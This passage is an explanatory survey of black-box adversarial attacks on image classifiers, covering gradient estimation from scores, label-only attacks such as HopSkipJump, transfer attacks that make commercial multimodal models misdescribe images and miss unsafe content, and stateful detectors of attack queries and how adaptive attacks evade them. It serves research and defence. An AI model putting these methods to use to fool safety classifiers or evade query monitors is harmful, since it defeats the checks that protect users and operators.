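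These rates are for models that the researchers had set up themselves, although they are often quoted as attacks on Amazon and Google. The researchers uploaded MNIST to each service, which automatically trained a classifier on it. They therefore knew the task and the ten classes, and for Amazon and Google they took the starting images from MNIST's test set. Both of those models already misclassified about 8% of the unaltered digits. The attacks were also untargeted, meaning the attacker did not choose which wrong label the model gave, and as ε grew, MetaMind labelled most of the altered digits as 4 or 8. A change of 0.3 to every pixel is large, although people can still read the digits.

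Papernot and colleagues showed that hiding the gradient is a poor defence. They trained a network with defensive distillation and found that FGSM failed against it when they used the network's own gradients but worked when they used a substitute's. The substitute had learned similar decisions without the flattened gradients. Adversarial training with small changes had the same weakness. A network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of examples computed from its own gradient at ε = 0.3, but 38.54% of those computed from a substitute. When they trained the network at ε = 0.3 instead, it misclassified only 1.31% of the substitute's examples.

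### Recovering a gradient from scores

Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues discarded because their method was designed to use only labels. An attacker who keeps these scores can estimate the target's gradient directly and avoid the risk that examples won't transfer from a substitute model.

The small classifier shows how. The attacker queries the original input and then raises one value at a time by 0.1:

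| Input | Score | Change ÷ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | |
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | −2 |

The last column is the gradient, (2, −1, 3, −2). The attacker has recovered it exactly with five queries because the classifier is linear, and can now run FGSM as if they had the weights. For a deep network, the step has to be small and the result is an approximation.

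A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the same method needs 150,529 queries for one gradient. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, each gradient would take about 84 minutes, and PGD needs a new one at every step.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, turned this idea into a working attack. (Their first author is not the Chen who developed HopSkipJump.) The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation using only a function's values. ZOO follows the Carlini-Wagner attack but replaces the logits, which a service does not reveal, with the logarithms of the class probabilities F:

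f(x, t) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ , −κ )

Nothing is lost in this exchange except numerical precision. Softmax divides all the classes by the same total, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. ZOO then estimates the slope for pixel i by moving that pixel a little both ways:

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is an input with 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else, and h is 0.0001. Measuring on both sides is more accurate than measuring on one, but takes two queries per pixel. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, uses images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a full gradient would need 536,406 queries.

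ZOO estimates the slopes for 128 randomly chosen pixel values at a time instead of computing the full gradient. It changes those values, then repeats the process with another random set. For large images, it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the photograph, which leaves 3,072 values to optimise instead of 268,203. On difficult images, it refines the pattern in stages and samples more often from the regions where changes have been largest, usually around the main object.

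Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box attack it imitates and with attacks that used substitute models trained by Papernot and colleagues' method. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner with full access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
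| Substitute with FGSM | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Substitute with Carlini-Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

ZOO's changes were also nearly as small as the white-box attack's. On CIFAR-10, its targeted changes had an average L2 size of 0.399, against 0.380 for the white-box attack. The substitutes did far worse than the commercial tests had suggested and were almost useless for targeted attacks, but they needed much less computation. Each substitute took six to eight minutes to train, and FGSM then needed a few thousandths of a second per image. On MNIST, ZOO could send up to 768,000 queries per image for each value of the constant c that it tried.

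In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Each attack ran for at most 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, which took about 20 minutes. The white-box attack succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large. Chen and colleagues also attempted one targeted attack, to make the network classify a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano. It first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. That many queries was acceptable for a researcher with a local copy of the network, but not for a customer of a paid service.

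### Random directions and Google Cloud Vision

Much of ZOO's cost comes from testing pixels individually. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. They adapted an older optimisation method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It draws m random patterns u₁ to u_m from a normal distribution, adds and subtracts each of them, and compares the probabilities that the target gives to the chosen class y:

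ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σᵢ [ P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The attack weights each pattern by how much it changes the probability, positively for an increase and negatively for a decrease. The weighted average approximates the gradient, and the attack takes an ordinary PGD step with the sign of that estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001 and 50 queries per estimate, which is 25 patterns with one query on each side.

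A simple version on the small classifier uses a random pattern of +1s and −1s, such as (1, 1, 1, −1). With two queries, the attacker finds that the score rises by 6 for each unit moved in this direction, and multiplies the pattern by 6 to get the estimate (6, 6, 6, −6). This is a poor match for the true gradient, (2, −1, 3, −2), but three of the four signs are right. Moving each value by 0.1 against the estimated signs lowers the score by 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the best possible move. This pattern was fairly lucky, since the average drop over all 16 patterns is 0.35. But the average of the 16 estimates is exactly (2, −1, 3, −2), so the errors cancel as the attacker draws more patterns and averages the estimates.

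There is little reason to estimate the gradient when a model has only four inputs, because five queries give the exact answer. For a model with 268,203 inputs, 25 patterns cannot closely approximate the full gradient, but they give each pixel a slightly better than even chance of moving the right way. An attacker can take hundreds of these steps with a small fraction of the queries needed to compute one exact gradient.

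Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images, a random target class for each and an L∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 gradient estimates. They estimated that it used two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods, but they did not run ZOO under the same conditions because ZOO minimises the L2 norm, while their attack limits the L∞ norm. They cited the image-recognition company Clarifai, which charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22, and estimating a single gradient pixel by pixel for a 224 by 224 image would cost about $355.

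NES needs the probability of the target class, but many services report only the few classes with the highest scores. If the attacker wants a picture of skiers to come back as "dog", the original picture gives no score for "dog" at all, and there is nothing to increase. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from the other end. Their partial-information attack begins with a photograph of a dog and alternates between two operations:

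- It pulls every pixel closer to the picture of the skiers, by as much as it can while "dog" remains among the reported classes.
- It uses NES to raise the score for "dog" again, which makes room for the next pull.

The attack ends when the image is within ε of the image of the skiers and "dog" is the top class. With access to only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% of the Inception-v3 images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Hiding all the other scores therefore increased the number of queries about fourfold but did not prevent the attack.

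Ilyas and colleagues then tried their attack on the Google Cloud Vision API. Unlike the Google service in the substitute experiments, which trained models on customers' data, Cloud Vision came already trained on Google's own images. The attackers therefore knew neither the training data nor the full list of several thousand classes. The service returned a varying number of labels with "confidence scores" that did not behave like probabilities. With ε = 0.1, they altered a photograph of skiers so that it still looked like skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The service still returned "snow" at 84%. This was a much stricter test than attacking a custom digit classifier, since it was a targeted attack on a finished commercial product. However, one published example is little evidence of how often such attacks work, and it needed twice the ε used in the Inception-v3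 tests.

### Square Attack

The score attacks described so far all estimate a gradient and then follow it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can do better with random search, without estimating a gradient. The attacker tries a random change, sends one query, and keeps the change only if the score improves.

Square Attack makes this efficient through its choice of changes. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the pixel values by the full ε. In each round, it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets all the pixels inside to either +ε or −ε from the original. It keeps the square only if the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival shrinks. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. On a 224 by 224 image, they start at about 50 pixels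 a side, or 5% of the image, and shrink to about 3 pixels a side by the end of 10,000 rounds.

The small classifier has too few input values for squares, but the search works the same way. With ε = 0.1, suppose the random start shifts the four values by (+, +, −, −). The score is still 0.8.

| Proposed shift | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (−, +, −, −) | 0.4 | Keep |
| (−, −, −, −) | 0.6 | Discard |
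| (−, +, −, +) | 0.0 | Keep |

After four queries, including the first, the search has reached the same boundary point as FGSM, (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). It got there by comparing only which of two inputs scored lower, without measuring how much any single value matters.

Large squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square filters. A uniform block can push many filters fully in one direction, while scattered pixel changes partly cancel inside each filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network. Changing random scattered pixels took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and giving each colour channel in the square a single sign reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91.

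Square Attack needed about a quarter as many queries for a targeted attack as Ilyas and colleagues' method did on the same Inception-v3 architecture and with the same L∞ limit of 0.05. The ratio is approximate because the images and target classes differed.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probability of the target class | Targeted | 99.2% | 11,550 |
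| NES, partial information | Top class and its probability | Targeted | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Square Attack | All class scores | Targeted | 100% | 2,859 |
| Square Attack | All class scores | Untargeted | 99.7% | 24 |

Half of the successful untargeted attacks needed no more than 24 queries, too few for any rate limit to stop. On a third network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. The averages are higher, at 197 queries on Inception-v3 and 4,584 for targeted attacks, because a minority of images are much harder to attack.

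Square Attack performs less well under the L2 norm, where a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Its targeted L2 attacks on Inception-v3 failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for Bandits, an older attack that estimates gradients.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed that Square Attack copes well with gradient masking, which is why AutoAttack includes it. They tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes, using L2 changes of up to 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left the network with 36.0% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left it with 2.4%.

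### When transfer fails

Score attacks have to query the target for every image. A transfer attack can work without any queries if a suitable substitute already exists, and by the late 2010s anyone could download accurate ImageNet classifiers. But the results of transfer attacks vary far more. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on Clarifai by Liu and colleagues, who optimised images on several public ImageNet networks at once. Only 18% of the targeted examples worked.

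Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and examined what affects their success rates. The most important factor is how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data. Most transfer studies train the substitute and target models on the same dataset, so the two learn similar distinctions. Suya and colleagues consider it more realistic that an attacker has plenty of images from a different source, but they found no published attack designed for that case. Transfer rates fall when the datasets don't overlap, so results from studies that use the same dataset for both models probably overstate what an outsider could do.

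Transfer is also harder when the attack is targeted, the target model is adversarially trained, or the permitted change is smaller. With a limit of 16/255, almost every attack on an ordinary network succeeds nearly all the time, but in harder settings at 8/255, success rates can fall below 60%.

Some of the reported weakness comes from attackers, who often stop too early because an attack usually fools the substitute almost at once. Suya and colleagues found that success on the target continued to rise long afterwards if the attack kept running. The success rate of one targeted attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. Against an adversarially trained network, however, success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the substitute kept changing until the end. Without querying the target, an attacker has no reliable way to tell whether running longer will help.

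The two approaches work well together when an attacker can make some queries. Suya and colleagues first tried transfer from four substitutes, then ran Square Attack only on the images where transfer had failed. This combination succeeded on every image, as did Square Attack alone, but it reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117. ODS-RGF, a more elaborate method that used the same substitutes to guide its gradient estimates, averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Its developers had compared it with Square Attack without substitutes, so they credited the method with a gain that came largely from the extra models.

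The survey also shows that attacks use partial scores poorly. Commercial services commonly report scores for a few top classes, but only one of the 164 attacks, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for this. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use the top score alone. The adapted version outperformed the Ilyas attack but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. In targeted tests with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with every class score succeeded almost every time.

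### Transfer to closed multimodal models

Multimodal models, language models that also accept images, gave transfer attacks a new kind of target. The major commercial ones return text instead of class scores, so NES and Square Attack can't be used on them directly. An attacker can still alter an image using a substitute model and then submit it to the commercial one. Attackers also try to transfer text suffixes from open language models to closed ones, but pixels are easier to optimise than text.

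The usual substitutes are versions of CLIP, an openly available model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, with similar embeddings for a picture and its description. The attacker picks a source image and a target image, then changes the source until CLIP gives it nearly the same embedding as the target. If the closed model represents images similarly, it will describe the target scene when given the altered source. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) presented one such attack, FOA-Attack, with examples that misled versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

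Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, improved on it considerably with a method called O-Attack. Earlier attacks matched only the final layer of CLIP. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP's layers with those of two open multimodal models and found that some slightly earlier layers resembled them more closely. O-Attack therefore matches several late layers at once. It also randomly disables parts of the substitutes during the search and looks at varying crops of the image. For each substitute and crop it computes how well the altered image matches the target, then minimises

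−(mean match) + λ · (variance of the match)

The variance term penalises a change that works well on one substitute model but badly on another, because such a change is less likely to work on an unknown model. The full loss has one part of this form for the target image and another for its captions.

The attack sends no queries to the target during optimisation. Nie and colleagues ran 300 optimisation steps with three CLIP models and limited the change to 16/255 per pixel. They tested the results in September 2026.

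| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of ten commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AnyAttack | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% |

These are all transfer attacks that rely on open image encoders, and the first two date from 2025. An evaluator who had tried only those would have concluded that commercial models were almost immune to transferred images. FOA-Attack and O-Attack use the same three substitutes, so the difference between them comes entirely from the optimisation.

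The success criterion is looser than for classifiers. The target model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.5 counts as a success, so a description that captures only part of the target scene may qualify. On six of the commercial models, O-Attack's average success rate fell as the change to the image shrank, from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

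Two other tests do not depend on that rating. In one, Nie and colleagues asked the six models questions about photographs, and the models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% when the photographs were altered. In the other, they asked newer models whether images from a collection of unsafe pictures were safe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the original images as unsafe but only 9.1% of the altered ones, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. At high reasoning effort, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 in the description test rose from 64% to 70%.

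O-Attack has to optimise each image separately. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, looked for a single perturbation that steers any image towards a chosen target. An attacker can compute such a perturbation once and then add it to any number of images. On images not used in the optimisation, their success rate was 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than that of the best earlier universal attack.

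## Attacks that see only the label: Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Many deployed classifiers return only a label, without gradients or scores. For example, a content filter accepts or blocks a photograph, and a phone unlocks or stays locked. Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so label-only attacks search mostly near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip the label.

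Papernot and colleagues had already used substitute models to attack targets that returned only labels, but they had shown this working only on simple images such as digits and traffic signs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which queries the target directly and was the first effective label-only attack on ImageNet networks.

### Boundary Attack

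Gradient attacks usually start from the original image and change it until the label flips. Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and makes it look more and more like the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise, redrawn until the model gives it some class other than the original's. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the model assigns to the target class. Each round then has three steps:

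1. Draw a random change whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original. Adjust it so that the image moves sideways, staying at the same distance from the original.
2. Query the result. If the attack no longer succeeds, discard the change and draw another.
3. Otherwise, move a fraction ε of the way towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if it still succeeds, and go back to the old one if not.

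Suppose an attack on the small four-input classifier has reached a point just on the "negative" side of (0.34, 0.5, 0.34, 0.5), about 0.226 from the original (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A sideways step that raises x₄ leads to about (0.342, 0.5, 0.342, 0.539), which is just as far from the original and still "negative". Moving 5% of the way from there towards the original keeps the label and cuts the distance to 0.215. The opposite sideways step, which lowers x₄, changes the label back to "positive", so the attack discards it.

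The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Over a short enough distance, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways steps should land on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, and the attack reduces δ. If half or more do, it increases δ. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on how many steps towards the original succeed. Those steps have to get shorter as the image nears the original, and the attack stops when ε is close to zero.

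Brendel and colleagues scored each attack by the median squared change per pixel value, so lower is better. The table gives their untargeted results.

| Attack | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DeepFool | Gradients | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradients | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
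| Boundary Attack | Labels | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's score was less than half of Carlini-Wagner's, but the scores are squared, so its changes were about two-thirds as long. This is weaker evidence for label-only attacks than it looks. Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with its default settings, and both attacks did worse than DeepFool, a gradient attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. In targeted attacks, Carlini-Wagner found smaller changes than Boundary Attack on all three networks tested.

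Boundary Attack also needed far more computation. On ResNet-50, it made an average of 1.2 million predictions per image. Carlini-Wagner made 16,000 predictions and computed 16,000 gradients, and DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. But much of Boundary Attack's computation goes into shrinking changes that are already hard to see. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only the cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

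FGSM failed completely against networks trained with defensive distillation, which masks their gradients, but Boundary Attack still worked. Its score rose only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the changes it needed were about 1.5 times as long. Brendel and colleagues therefore agree with Carlini and Wagner that distillation adds little robustness.

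Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognised over 500 brands and another over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but they used only the top name. The attack succeeded if the service gave a different name or none. For a few images, such as ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the changes were as small as on ImageNet. Most scored between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which is roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value, and some altered images were slightly noisy. They presented five altered images for each model and gave no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a finished product but not how often.

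### HopSkipJump

When a sideways step fails, Boundary Attack discards it and learns nothing from it. HopSkipJump uses the failures too, since a point on the wrong side of the boundary says as much about the boundary's direction as a point on the right side. Chen and colleagues (the HopSkipJump group, not the developers of ZOO) built each round from three parts:

1. **Boundary search.** Binary search along the line between the current adversarial image and the original, stopping just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
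2. **Direction estimate.** Query random points close to the boundary point and combine their labels into an estimate of the direction that leads most directly into the adversarial region.
3. **Step.** Move in that direction. In round t, the first step tried is the current distance from the original divided by √t. Halve it until the attack succeeds.

The step in part 3 usually takes the image further from the original. The next binary search then approaches the original from a new direction and usually reaches the boundary at a closer point.

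With x for the boundary point and u₁ to u_B for random directions of length 1, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here φ is +1 if the query succeeds as an attack and −1 if it doesn't. The formula resembles the one in NES, the score-based attack, but NES weights each direction by how much the score changes, while HopSkipJump can use only the sign of that change. Chen and colleagues proved that the expected direction of the estimate approaches the true gradient direction as δ shrinks, if x is on the boundary. Far from the boundary, all nearby points have the same label and the random directions mostly cancel. Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so the attack subtracts the average of φ before combining the directions, which reduces the error. It uses 100 queries for the first estimate and increases the number in proportion to √t.

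On the small classifier, the attacker can start from (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), which is "negative" and 0.707 from the original. The binary search goes as follows:

| Query | Share of the way from the original to the start | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | negative |
| 2 | 0.250 | positive |
| 3 | 0.375 | negative |
| 4 | 0.313 | positive |
| 5 | 0.344 | negative |
| 6 | 0.328 | negative |
| 7 | 0.320 | negative |

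Seven queries locate a boundary point at about (0.34, 0.5, 0.34, 0.5), 0.226 from the original. The nearest boundary point is 0.189 away, but it can't be on the line between the original and the starting point, because those two differ only in x₁ and x₃.

Suppose the attacker now queries all 16 points that differ from this one by 0.01, up or down, in each value. The estimated direction is proportional to (−3, 1, −5, 3), which is very close to the ideal direction, the classifier's gradient with its signs reversed, (−2, 1, −3, 2). The attacker takes one step in the estimated direction and runs another seven-query binary search, which reduces the distance to about 0.20. The attacker has now used 31 queries and seen only labels.

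An image has far more than four values, and the estimate gets much worse. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived an approximation for the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. With n queries and d input values at the boundary, it comes to

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/2n)

With 100 queries, this gives 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, so each early step makes much less progress on the ImageNet photograph.

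The table gives the median L2 distance from the original that Chen and colleagues measured after a fixed number of queries.

| Target and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
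| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's advantage is largest when the attacker can make few queries. On CIFAR-10, its perturbation was down to 0.56 after 1,000 queries, or less than 3 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value, while Boundary Attack's was still 2.34 after 5,000. HopSkipJump also caught up with white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Its targeted version needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the average perturbation of 0.33 from targeted Carlini-Wagner.

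In targeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump did not match the gradient-based Carlini-Wagner method. After 20,000 queries, its median distance was 10.95, over eleven times Carlini-Wagner's 0.96. Chen and colleagues suggest that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the search in a poor local minimum. They also report that HopSkipJump reached the white-box distance on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but this compares untargeted HopSkipJump with targeted Carlini-Wagner, which had the harder task.

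HopSkipJump also has an L∞ version, which Boundary Attack lacks. Chen and colleagues ran it with 50,000 queries against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. It reduced the network's accuracy to 87.58%, slightly below the 89.3% after Mądry and colleagues' longest PGD run, although the two tests may not have used the same digits. A label-only attack was therefore at least competitive with a standard gradient attack on one of the few defences that had held up.

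Later attacks tried to use even fewer queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes two. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its random directions from a smaller space. SurFree doesn't estimate the gradient and instead uses the geometry of the boundary to search for good directions.

### When the answers are random

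Both attacks assume that the same image always gets the same label. Some defences deliberately break this assumption, for example by adding noise to each image before classifying it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that even a little randomness spoiled HopSkipJump. They replaced a small share of an MNIST network's labels with random wrong ones and measured the median L2 distance, divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

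| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers do the most damage in the binary search. If the first answer in the small classifier's search were wrongly "positive", the attacker would search only the half of the line further from the original and end 0.359 away from it instead of 0.226. All 16 neighbours of that point are "negative", so the direction estimate would be zero. On an MNIST digit, HopSkipJump's default tolerance requires about 15 binary-search queries. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 15 are right is 46%. Wrong answers affect the direction estimate much less because it averages over many points. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, at that error rate it needs about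 23% more queries to be as accurate as it would be with no wrong answers.

PopSkipJump, a replacement for HopSkipJump, assumes that the probability of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line to the original image. After each answer, it updates its estimates of the curve's midpoint, the curve's steepness and the noise level, then queries the point where the next answer should be most informative. It uses the noise level to work out how many queries the direction estimate needs. On a model with no randomness, it behaves almost exactly like HopSkipJump.

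Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump against several published defences that randomise the model or its input, including random cropping and resizing. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump's changes were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the undefended network. The researchers conclude that such defences add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. That is true of the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the randomness still helps against an attacker with a limited query budget, because each round takes more queries. At high noise levels, a single attack could need a million.

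### Query limits and near-duplicates

Neither Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute nor the Clarifai prices that Ilyas and colleagues quoted would stop a determined attacker with one image to disguise. At that rate and those prices, a full run of Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 would take about 11 hours and cost about $2,900. A HopSkipJump run of 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes and cost less than $50.

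Operators can also detect the attacks from their queries, because both send thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that keeps a record of each account's recent queries. A neural network turns every image into a short list of numbers, and similar-looking images get similar lists. The detector uses these lists to measure the average distance from each new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the record. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator bans the account and clears the record. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, sent in random order, would trigger the detector.

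The measure of an attack is then the number of accounts it uses up. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack succeeded every time but needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, or one for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison, so it caught the attack almost as early as it could each time. The label-only version of NES triggered 6,377 detections in 325,200 queries, the same rate.

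Banning accounts works only if accounts are hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers have many accounts, so they kept a single record of queries from all users. Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes a code for each short run of pixels and keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint. If two fingerprints share more than 25 codes, it treats the images as near-duplicates and rejects the new one. It detected HopSkipJump after an average of 6 queries on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet, and Boundary Attack after 28 on CIFAR-10 and 48 on ImageNet. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, neither attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the account-based detector, an attacker who kept switching accounts succeeded 100% of the time with HopSkipJump and 82% with Boundary Attack.

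These results didn't hold up against adaptive attacks. In 2023, Feng and colleagues raised attackers' success rates against Blacklight and three similar detectors from almost zero to almost 100%.

False alarms are another problem, because some harmless customers send near-duplicates. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras. Blacklight's false-positive rate averaged 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, mostly because of the stills. Tuning Blacklight to remove the false alarms reduced the share of attack queries it detected from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet.

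Lee and colleagues' detector adds a second check. Once it has found a group of similar images, it tests whether the model's scores for them drift over time. Scores drift during an attack because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. The operator can see these scores even if the attacker can't. The detector caught nearly all the attack queries, with an average false-positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Successive camera stills, whose scores could in principle drift too, caused no false alarms in a separate test. Lee and colleagues also report that the detector withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, but earlier detectors had also looked strong in their developers' own tests.

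*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that training a substitute by Papernot and colleagues' method also produces near-duplicate queries, so this kind of monitoring can catch it too. A transfer attack from a ready-made substitute needs no such queries, so the monitoring can't detect it.

### The cost of flagged queries

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. For someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter, they are not. An upload that the filter accepts costs almost nothing, while one that it flags may count towards a suspension. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore define the cost of an attack as

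cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where the Qs are numbers of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. They ran existing attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the original class. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the median change down to a set size.

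| Attack | Size of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

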